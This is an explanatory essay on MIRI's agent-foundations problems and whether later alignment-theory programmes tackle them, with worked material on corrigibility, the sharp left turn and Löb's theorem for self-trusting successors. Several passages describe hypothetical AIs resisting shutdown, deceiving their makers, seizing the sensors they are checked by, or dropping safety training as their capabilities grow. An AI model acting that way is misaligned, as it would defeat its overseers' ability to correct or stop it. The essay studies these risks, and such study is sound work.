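# Do newer alignment-theory programmes attack the problems MIRI found hard, or easier ones?

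## What was MIRI trying to solve, and what did it say had failed?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence pursue goals that its makers, or people in general, would endorse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, took up the subject around 2003, when hardly anyone else worked on it. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are and how people could build or understand them reliably. In 2024 it closed its agent-foundations team, having concluded that alignment research as a whole, including its own, was moving too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. Researchers elsewhere still work on the problems MIRI posed, and some report progress. If they are solving those problems, MIRI's failure provides little evidence about how hard alignment is in itself, but it may provide more if they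 are solving easier, related ones.

### Agents and utility functions

An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions by what it predicts they will bring about. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

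$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

This sum is the expected utility of action $a$, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action for which it is largest.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated the idea with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Mickey Mouse wants a cauldron filled, so he gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Suppose that after a few buckets the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, giving it an expected utility of 0.999. Another bucket might raise that to 0.9999, since there could be a leak or "full" could mean slightly above the brim, so the broom keeps fetching water. The flooded floor does not affect its utility. Mickey's own utility function would have included other terms, such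 as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. Soares identified two separate faults. Mickey left out most of what he cared about, and the instruction to maximise turned a modest task into one with no natural stopping point.

Much of MIRI's mathematics starts from the idea that an advanced AI will behave *as if* it had a utility function, whatever its code looks like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave the standard argument for this in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides in a circle. Gambles can cause a similar loss. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a coin flip in front of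 it. Someone with these preferences will pay a penny before the flip to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin lands heads, another penny to switch back. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent advanced enough to have stopped losing money in these ways will behave as if it had a utility function. Some later work on shutdown starts by rejecting part of this picture.

### The four problems

MIRI released its research agenda in December 2014 with six supporting papers and named it "Agent Foundations" in 2016, according to a note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Some of its topics are mainly groundwork, such as decision theory and reasoning about mathematical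 facts one has not yet worked out. Four of its problems bear directly on whether an AI stays safe.

An agent has **reflective stability** if it keeps its goals and ways of reasoning when it can rewrite itself or build successors. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. He can foresee that taking it would lead to murders, and he does not want anyone murdered. MIRI wanted a formal agent that provably makes the same kind of choice about its own code. The hard case is a successor cleverer than its builder, because the builder would have to be just as clever to check in advance every move the successor makes. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They thought people would probably build superintelligence only by way of an earlier system that improves itself. The outcome would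 then depend on how well that earlier system judges its own changes.

An agent is **corrigible** if it lets its makers correct, retrain or shut it down, and helps them keep that power. The broom is not corrigible. It can't fill cauldrons while suspended, so it does better by its own measure if it stops Mickey from reaching the off switch, even if it has no survival instinct. Rewarding the broom for being suspended can instead give it a reason to trick Mickey into pressing the switch. The shutdown problem is the narrower task of building a competent agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to influence whether it is asked. Soares and Fallenstein wanted ways of reasoning that never give an AI a motive to deceive, which is a stricter goal than catching its deceptions.

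**Ontology identification** means finding which parts of an AI's model of the world human concepts refer to. Suppose someone wants an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the AI models the world in terms of quantum physics, its model may contain nothing labelled "atom", and the instruction has no meaning until someone works out which parts of the model correspond to atoms. Scoring the AI on what its sensors report would avoid this problem, but then a capable agent's best strategy is to take over the sensors.

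**Value specification** is the task of conveying to an AI what humans want, in a form it will act on. A powerful system told to cure cancer might kidnap people for its experiments. The person giving the order meant "without doing anything bad", but that condition depends on a great deal of shared knowledge that nobody has written down. Teaching by example can also fail. An AI trained on pictures of happy people labelled "good" might build simple animatronic figures that smile. Soares and Fallenstein did not expect greater intelligence to help, because an AI could understand exactly what its makers meant and still not be motivated to do it, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

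MIRI thought a powerful AI would need all four problems solved because each solution covers a gap that the others leave. Good values in an AI's first version don't help if the second version drops them. An agent can't act on a value about people if it can't identify those people in its model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein included corrigibility because they thought mistakes in early systems were inevitable. But corrigibility is in tension with reflective stability, because an agent that protects its goals will by default protect mistaken ones too. Soares and Fallenstein also argued that programmers could not safely leave this work to the AI, because an AI with a motive to deceive them should not be trusted to fix the problem.

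MIRI offered these problems as a way to reduce confusion, not as a blueprint. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the aim "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. The model was computer chess, where Claude Shannon described how an ideal program would search every line of play. That search is infeasible, but afterwards people at least knew what a practical program was approximating. In the 2017 talk, Soares applied the same test to alignment and reported being unable, even with an arbitrarily large computer, to write a program that safely put a strawberry on a plate, or one that filled the universe with diamond. Answers in principle, under generous assumptions about computing power, would have counted as progress.

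### What failed in 2020

MIRI had changed course several times before. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and the organisation turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community around existential risk, and made agent foundations its focus in 2013, according to the history in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024).

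In 2017 the main effort moved again, to a set of engineering-heavy research directions. MIRI (2017) announced that these would add to agent foundations, which would continue. Soares's account a year later is deliberately vague on technical detail, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private. The researchers were building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their theoretical intuitions. They hoped to replace gradient descent, the procedure of many small adjustments used to train neural networks, with new foundations for optimisation that people could inspect and steer. Part of the appeal was that good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare sort of mathematician. Soares presented the new work as an attack on the same confusions from other angles, so the two lines of research were closely related but distinct.

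In December 2020 Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the non-public push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He was not referring to agent foundations or to alignment research in general. In the same document, MIRI named two pieces of agent theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without first fixing a boundary between agent and environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

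Soares also defined the failure rather narrowly, to mean that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep their main efforts there, partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought remained. Soares cited no theorem or experiment that ruled out the approach, and could not say whether the cause was MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the domain itself or a flaw in the underlying theory. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for that theory. Because the details are unpublished, outsiders have little basis for choosing among the three explanations.

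### What MIRI said in 2024

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that the alignment field as a whole, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what the problem requires. It also said that most of the field works on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties", or approaches the problem in a way that assumes those difficulties away. Work is orthogonal if complete success at it would leave the core difficulties unsolved. MIRI names no researcher or programme in making this claim, so the claim has to be judged case by case. Later that year, in a status update for donors, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research at MIRI and in the wider field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

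Both verdicts measure progress against a deadline. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years, and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that people of present-day intelligence should work on enhancing human intelligence first and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who result. That is closer to a claim about the difficulty of the problem itself, but the footnote also says that hopes varied among the staff.

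The update made policy and public communication MIRI's likely priorities, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, recorded a dissent in the document. Thiergart accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term. Thiergart thought MIRI should hire more empirical researchers and use its experience in agent foundations to build theory that could support safety standards. Thiergart also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. The dissent was about what MIRI should do next and did not dispute the low estimate of past progress.

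The agent-foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team inside the organisation, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. In the comments on the newsletter's forum version (2024), a MIRI staff member wrote that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member personally considered its existence a net good.

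### Who carries on

Here, a "successor programme" is a line of alignment theory pursued mainly outside MIRI whose researchers claim progress on problems MIRI worked on. Most of the names below come from the third annual review of technical AI safety by Arb Research (2025), a research consultancy. Several of these people work independently or in very small groups.

- **Self-modification:** Abram Demski, a member of the disbanded team, set out in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) to continue, without an employer at the time, research on when agents preserve safety-relevant properties as they rewrite themselves.
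- **Shared concepts:** John Wentworth, David Lorell and Sam Eisenstat study how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts translate into another's.
- **Learning theory:** Vanessa Kosoy and Gergely Szücs are building a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it means for the two to be aligned.
- **Explaining networks:** Jacob Hilton, Mark Xu and Eric Neyman, at the Alignment Research Center, look for formal explanations of neural networks that would predict when an unfamiliar input will cause extreme behaviour.
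- **Assistance:** Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT model machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from them.
- **Values as practices:** The Meaning Alignment Institute and Full Stack Alignment, whose researchers include Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, reject the idea that a utility function can capture human values.

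## How can one tell whether a new problem is the old one?

Researchers seldom solve a hard problem in its original form. They revise it until they can make progress, and the revised problem may or may not keep what made the original hard. MIRI charges that most alignment work assumes the core difficulties away, that is, that the revised problems no longer contain them. This is hard to check, because researchers tend to describe their work in the same terms whether they have found a good approach to the original problem or moved on to a different one.

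### Six ways to change a problem

Suppose a museum consists of rooms joined by corridors, and a guard standing in a room can watch every corridor that leads out of it. In computer science, the vertex cover problem is to find the smallest number of guards who can together watch every corridor. The rooms are the vertices of a graph, the corridors are its edges, and the task is to find the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. In a star graph with five leaves (a central room and five others joined only to it), the answer is 1, because a guard in the central room can watch all five corridors.

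Large graphs are much harder. Someone stuck on one can change the problem in at least six ways:

- **Idealise it.** With unlimited computing power, one can simply check every possible set of rooms. The star has six rooms and therefore $2^6 = 64$ sets, but a museum with 100 rooms has about $10^{30}$.
- **Restrict the setting.** If the museum has no loops, there is a fast exact method, which starts from the dead ends and puts each guard one room further in.
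- **Weaken the requirement.** The standard approximation picks any unwatched corridor, posts guards at both ends, and repeats until every corridor has a guard. No two of the corridors it picks share a room, so any solution needs at least one guard for each of them. The method therefore never uses more than twice the minimum.
- **Split it into parts.** One can solve each wing of the museum separately. This works if no corridor joins the wings. Otherwise somebody still has to watch the connecting corridors.
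- **Go around it.** Cameras would remove the need for guards.
- **Deny that it exists.** Perhaps nobody can steal anything from the corridors.

On the star, the approximation picks one corridor, posts two guards and stops, although the smallest vertex cover needs only one. That answer is good enough if the museum can afford two guards, but useless if it can afford only one. The budget is not part of the mathematical problem, so whether someone has solved the same problem is a separate question from whether the solution is good enough for the purpose. A substitute problem is one whose solution leaves the main obstacle of the original in place, but solving a substitute is sometimes enough.

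MIRI's standard for alignment also allowed some risk of failure. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the search for provable safety guarantees "silly". He was willing to count an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

MIRI preferred to change problems by idealising them. According to *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, Soares had described MIRI's work in 2015 as guided by what would remain unsolvable "even if the challenge were far simpler". If the simple version is really part of the full problem, nobody can solve the full problem without being able to solve the simple one. But a solution to the simple version may work only because of what the simplification removed, and it is not always obvious that the simple version is part of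 the full problem. Soares treats filling the universe with diamond as strictly easier than safely making two identical strawberries, since a diamond-maker doesn't have to be corrigible. A commenter pointed out that the method for giving an AI a goal might depend on the goal, in which case real progress on teaching an AI human values could be of no use for diamonds.

Splitting a problem into components carries a different risk. A component can look sound because the hard part has moved to another component, whose designers in turn describe it as someone else's job. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT (2025) recommends that beginners practise finding the flaws in complete proposals for a safe and useful AGI before they work on components. Otherwise, TsviBT thinks, they will not learn to spot these "shell games".

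### The sharp left turn

Soares's test for sorting alignment research depends on a view of where the difficulty lies. Soares predicts that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough for it to threaten the world more or less on its own, but that its alignment will not carry over. Soares calls this the sharp left turn. It need not involve an AI rewriting its own code, since humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

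The main analogy repeats Soares and Fallenstein's example of natural selection and contraceptives and adds a point about timing. Apes could not reason about genetic fitness, so they could not have eaten or mated for its sake, but their appetites served it quite well. An observer who had checked only the apes would have found nothing wrong. The mismatch showed only in humans, who could reason about fitness and still did not pursue it.

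Soares compares general competence to a well. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, so a system that improves at any of them slides further in. Nothing similar pulls its goals towards the ones its makers intended. Competence also works against earlier safety training, because a capable agent, like Mickey's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, has a reason to avoid being shut down.

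Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in video games. It teaches them to follow objectives given in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. Everything goes well, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's capabilities begin to generalise far beyond its training (the "sharp left turn"). Its training against wishful thinking still works, since clear thinking is useful for any goal, but its training to accept removal stops working.

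If this is right, good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence of how an AI will behave after it. Soares accepts that this is inconvenient, and said in advance that a language model's skill at moral questions would not count as evidence either way. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and perhaps seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn could too. Soares did not say which thresholds, so there is no agreed way to count the large gains in AI since 2022 for or against the prediction.

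Other researchers dispute the premise. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) reviews several years of the argument. Quintin Pope, one of the main critics, held that humans leapt ahead because they, unlike other animals, could pass on ideas in bulk. Language models already absorb human ideas in bulk, so Pope expects no second leap of that kind. Byrnes replies that progress also requires telling good ideas from bad ones and building on the good ones indefinitely. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep creating situations unlike any in its training. But Byrnes also thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, and takes seriously Beren Millidge's argument that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes is mostly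 pessimistic, but thinks much depends on how far AIs will learn on their own and how far people will supervise them.

### How Soares sorted the field

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares reviewed research programmes by whether each would remove the difficulty of the sharp left turn if it "succeeded by its own lights", and treated its chance of success separately. Soares doubted the key hypothesis behind John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme, which is that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognise them even in an alien mind. Soares still credited the programme, because success would give people a way to find an AI's concepts that kept working as the AI changed. Soares did not credit Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow AI services in place of one general system, because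 it aimed to avoid ever needing an AI that had taken the turn.

| Soares's verdict | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Attacks a piece of the difficulty | About three lines of research supported by MIRI; Soares names Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant |
| Might help if it succeeds far beyond expectation | Natural abstractions; perhaps interpretability (reading a network's internal workings), if it became good enough to redirect a new AGI |
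| Adds a little safety if others solve the core | Interpretability as practised in 2022; concept extrapolation, which would teach AIs to extend human concepts to new situations |
| Assumes the difficulty away or hopes to avoid it | Nine or more, including truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, AI services, political agreement between AI developers, and genetically enhanced human intelligence |

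Soares notes that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work passed the test, so the favourable end of the table is less independent of MIRI than it looks. Passing the test also did not mean that Soares had much hope for the work. He expected the approaches of Kosoy and Garrabrant to need about a century at the pace of the previous decade.

In 2022 Soares, one of MIRI's leading pessimists, nevertheless denied that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. Soares called it "normally hard", comparable to other scientific fields that people have mastered. Soares was pessimistic because so few people were working on the central difficulty, and explained the lack of progress mainly by that neglect. This affects what can be inferred from MIRI's record. Others who share much of Soares's outlook disagree. TsviBT thinks technical alignment is probably harder than anything humanity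 has ever done.

The survey's obvious weakness is that most of it consists of dialogues between Soares and imaginary versions of other researchers. Soares said so at the start, apologised for likely distortions and explained that checking the dialogues with their subjects had taken too long. One commenter replied that a critic should quote what people have published, since otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone holds the views being criticised.

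In several cases the disagreement was only partly real. Wentworth corrected the survey's description of his work. Soares's first example was Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on truthful AI, but Cotton-Barratt replied that the project had never been an attempt on the hard part. He accepted that he was not working on the central problem but denied that he had missed the point. Richard Ngo put perhaps a 20% probability on Soares's view. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he favours do little about a sharp left turn, and said this was because he thinks one is unlikely.

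Shah's reply shows that Soares's last group combines two different cases. Someone can assume a difficulty away without noticing, or can consider it and conclude that it probably won't arise. Better theory might help with the first, but the second is a disagreement about what future AI will be like.

### Must a difficulty be concrete?

Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, made a deeper objection in a comment on the survey. He thought researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and work on those. He argued that the "capabilities well" did not qualify because Soares had not said what the new abilities would consist of, or why a given alignment method would fail to keep up with them.

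Christiano's team tried to fill in such details by writing down ways in which an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of valid deduction, a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, or continued trial and error after release. For each ability, they asked whether a proposed alignment method would extend with it. They added any gap they found to their list of problems. Christiano found real problems this way, but none that looked fatal.

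Wentworth objected that describing the problem faithfully might be the hard part. If so, a researcher who works only on difficulties that are already clear would automatically fail. Wentworth also thought that people who see similar-looking bottlenecks in plan after plan should act on the pattern before they can formalise it, just as people can form a view of an updated vaccine without waiting for a full clinical trial.

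Christiano answered that being "concrete" means being able to give examples of the difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and change one's mind if the examples turn out wrong. It doesn't require being formal. He accepted patterns drawn from many failures, but denied that the sharp left turn was one, arguing that existing alignment plans all fail earlier, on concrete difficulties people can already state. In a comparison he admitted was unfair, he likened Wentworth's position to that of a sceptic who tells a cryptographer not to bother with a known attack because the real trouble is that security is hard. Wentworth replied, "I basically buy it."

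That concession supports Christiano's method of working, though it does not show that the sharp left turn won't happen. It also means that anyone who says a programme has missed the hard part should be able to show where the programme breaks. That standard is easy to meet in comparisons with MIRI, because several of MIRI's attempts stopped at a particular theorem or counterexample.

### Why a field might drift towards easy problems

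Two years later, Wentworth (2024) was harsher, comparing most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment* to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Its main explanation is selection. In its example, Alice and Bob are new to alignment. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. Funders can see that Bob has results far more easily than they can see whether the results matter. As this happens across the field, it fills with researchers like Bob.

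Wentworth describes a second mechanism, which operates within individual researchers. In his example, Carol is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether one could do without reliable sensors. She can't see where to start, so she goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AIs will handle the rest.

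*What just happened?* gives an example of this from OpenAI. Some researchers there worked on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, partly on the argument that a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI development. The history's more general point is that the future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their preferred project helps.

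None of this shows which research has gone astray. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, including to Soares's survey. Wentworth also grants that selection would favour easy problems even if those were the right ones. A researcher who had chosen a sensible simplification would also give Carol's excuses, so one has to examine the simplification itself to tell whether it is sensible.

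In the comments, Kosoy suggested another cause of the neglect that Soares complained of. In Kosoy's view, many people concluded that all research in that vein was doomed when MIRI in effect declared defeat, so fewer people were left to try it.

Leo Gao replied that work can lead to the core of a problem without looking as though it does, and he compared alignment with research on AI capabilities. For years, specialists in language and vision were confident that they knew where the hard part lay. They said that neural networks were learning surface patterns and missing the true essence of language, so making them larger was not progress towards intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws that now looks so important. The specialists' position became steadily harder to defend as the networks improved.

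Wentworth partly accepted this and offered his own criterion: work counts as progress if it is general enough to remain relevant once someone has solved the rest of the problem, when several other things will have changed in ways nobody can yet predict. The two then agreed that interpretability might pass. Wentworth thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. His criterion is more useful than Soares's in that one can apply it without believing in a sharp left turn, but it still requires a guess about what the rest of the solution will look like.

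There is also a positive case for choosing problems by tractability. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation. Another critic argued that, because published lists of the core problems disagree, most people's idea of the hard part must be wrong, and someone who sticks to theirs may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. Cotton-Barratt had only a vague sense of the hard part, and feared that tackling it head-on too early would produce work that later turned out to miss the point. To Cotton-Barratt, it seemed better to learn about neighbouring questions and check back from time to time.

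Much of this disagreement is about time. TsviBT calls ordinary science "great" but too slow to solve alignment, and thinks much the same of most agent foundations work. On this view, research can address the right problem and still be unlikely to solve it in time. TsviBT compares the task to reaching the moon starting from ancient Greek technology. Much current alignment research would be like making better naked-eye sketches of the moon. Agent foundations would be like mathematicians playing around, who would eventually discover the calculus that a moon mission needs, but only after a very long time.

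### Four questions

Anyone comparing a new result with one of MIRI's problems can ask four things.

1. **Where did the original obstacle go?** The original obstacle is the specific theorem, counterexample or gap that stopped MIRI's own attempts. A new result may overcome it, assume it away, move it to another part of the system or show that nobody needed to overcome it.
2. **What new assumption carries the weight?** One commenter on Soares's survey reported a proof that a certain agent, given a high enough setting of one parameter, would not try to kill everyone and would still eventually match human intelligence. The proof relies on realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but one should know that the proof depends on it.
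3. **Does the result survive a more capable agent?** The agent might learn a great deal after training, form new concepts or find options that its designers never considered. One can ask what happens then without taking a view on how suddenly such an agent will appear.
4. **Would it suffice for safety anyway?** This is the museum's budget. The answer depends on how capable the system is, how long the method has to work and what other safeguards are in place.

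One argument to test comes from Vivek Hebbar, in a conversation that Soares recounts. Suppose that people had a perfect measure of how good an AI's actions are. Each training step would then make the AI slightly more capable and slightly better aligned, so they could train until it was both. The argument avoids the problem of value specification by assuming a perfect measure. That assumption was fair, because Soares had claimed that alignment would fail even with one. According to Soares, the argument depends on the AI gaining its abilities through training. People got many of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than directly from natural selection. An AI that learned mostly in that way could become much more capable without becoming any better aligned, so the argument fails for the more capable agent Soares has in mind. It might still work for systems that gain nearly all their abilities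 during training.

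## Has anyone shown how an agent can trust its own successor?

The original obstacle to reflective stability is a theorem, so it is fairly easy to check whether later work gets past it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve building other agents very like themselves, with similar goals, which then approve others in turn. They called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way to build one fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and MIRI named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

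Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose an easy case, in which the successor reasons the same way as its builder and need not be any smarter. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat the case of a smarter successor, which Soares and Fallenstein call "Vingean reflection", as a harder version of the same problem. They add that an agent has no special control over its future self, which is just another part of its environment. An agent that expects to be running tomorrow therefore faces much the same problem of trust as one that builds a separate machine.

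### Löb's theorem

Consider an agent that acts only on proofs. It reasons in a formal theory $T$, a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action only after finding a proof in $T$ that the action is safe. Now it has to decide whether to switch on a successor that works in the same way. The successor will meet situations that the builder can't foresee, so the builder can't check the successor's actions one at a time. It needs a general argument:

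1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

Most people would accept this. The agent can't, because it has to make the whole argument inside $T$, and $T$ can't prove step 2 about itself. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$". Step 2 needs $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every claim $\varphi$ of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. An agent that could prove step 2 for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including harmful ones. Likewise, if it could prove step 2 for the claim that 0 = 1, it could prove that 0 = 1.

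The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". It also uses three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. First, if $T$ proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in $T$. Second, $T$ can prove that it has this first property. Third, if $T$ proves an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.

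1. Suppose that $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$", because that is what $L$ is.
2. $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, so it can combine the two and prove $\varphi$. This gives $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
3. By the assumption, $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so $\Box L \to \varphi$.
4. But $\Box L \to \varphi$ is just $L$. Since $T$ can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, $T$ has proved $L$.
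5. So $\Box L$ is true, $T$ can prove that too, and by step 3 it proves $\varphi$.

One option is to give the builder a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_1$ be $T$ plus the axiom that everything $T$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_1$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T$, but that successor can approve only agents that reason in something weaker than $T$. A line of a hundred generations would have to start with a hundred layers of extra axioms and give one up each time. Each generation would be logically weaker than the last, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

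### Early ways around it

The simplest response is to let the successor think but not act. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the builder can then treat it as a theorem-proving assistant and consider its conclusions one by one. A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because the builder has to vouch in advance for every judgement it might make. For an AI that edits its own code, the equivalent would be limiting which parts it may edit. Restricting the setting in this way gives up the case MIRI cared about.

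Another way is to change what the agent has to prove. James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, works through an idea that had been around for 13 years, using a toy problem. A program gets one of two questions: would it like some chocolate, and does it accept a given program as its successor? It should take the chocolate and make sure that every later program in the line does too. The natural design accepts a successor only after proving that every chain of programs starting from it will take the chocolate. That program can't accept its own copy, for the reason Löb's theorem gives. Payor changes the definition of a good program to

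$$\text{good}(X) \leftrightarrow X \text{ takes the chocolate, and for every } Y \text{ that } X \text{ accepts, } \Box\,\text{good}(Y)$$

The program now accepts $Y$ exactly when it finds a proof of $\text{good}(Y)$. The second condition then holds automatically, and the program accepts its copy.

The program has proved that there will be a proof at each step, but not that its descendants will take the chocolate. People who trust $T$ can draw that second conclusion from outside, so the designers, rather than the agent, must assume that $T$ is sound. That seems reasonable when $T$ is ordinary arithmetic. But the method is brittle, as Payor acknowledges. The program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, although such a successor would be harmless. It might well also reject a successor with a new and better way of reasoning, which is what self-improvement is supposed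 to produce.

MIRI also tried replacing proof with probability. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about what a program will do, even when the program can consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "liar" program that queries the oracle about its own behaviour and then does the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with even odds. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist as mathematical objects, though no ordinary computer program can be one. Agents equipped with a reflective oracle can consistently predict themselves and each other.

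Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Soares and three co-authors published in 2016, runs on an ordinary computer, though far too slowly to be practical. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. No efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. Early prices can be almost anything, but any pattern that a trader could keep exploiting eventually disappears.

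A logical inductor comes to trust its future self. Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be its probability for $\varphi$ on day $n$, and let $m$ be a later day. Roughly, as $n$ grows,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) \approx p\big) \approx p$$

If it learns that it will later assign a claim a 90% probability, it assigns the claim about 90% now. This is close to what step 2 needed, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

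The result is not a theory of safe action, for two reasons. First, it holds only in the limit. The inductor can make any finite number of mistakes along the way, so one bad successor would not violate the guarantee. Payor makes a similar point in the comments on the chocolate problem, where the guarantee is only that adversarial disturbances to the inductor's beliefs are finite in total. Second, the inductor only forms beliefs. An agent built from one would have to estimate the results of its actions, and it gets no data about actions it never takes, which probably include fundamental rewrites of its own code.

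### Learning instead of proving

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme is the most developed attempt to do without proof. Kosoy contrasts it with MIRI's older proof-based models in an interview with Will Petillo. The programme starts from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. Kosoy then looks for what these leave out. The programme rests on the hypothesis that learning captures most of what matters in thinking, and Kosoy thinks recent AI has strongly supported this hypothesis.

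The typical result in this field is a regret bound. An agent's regret in an environment $\mu$ is the difference between what the best possible policy would score there and what the agent's own policy $\pi$ scores:

$$\text{Regret}_\mu(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}[U] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[U]$$

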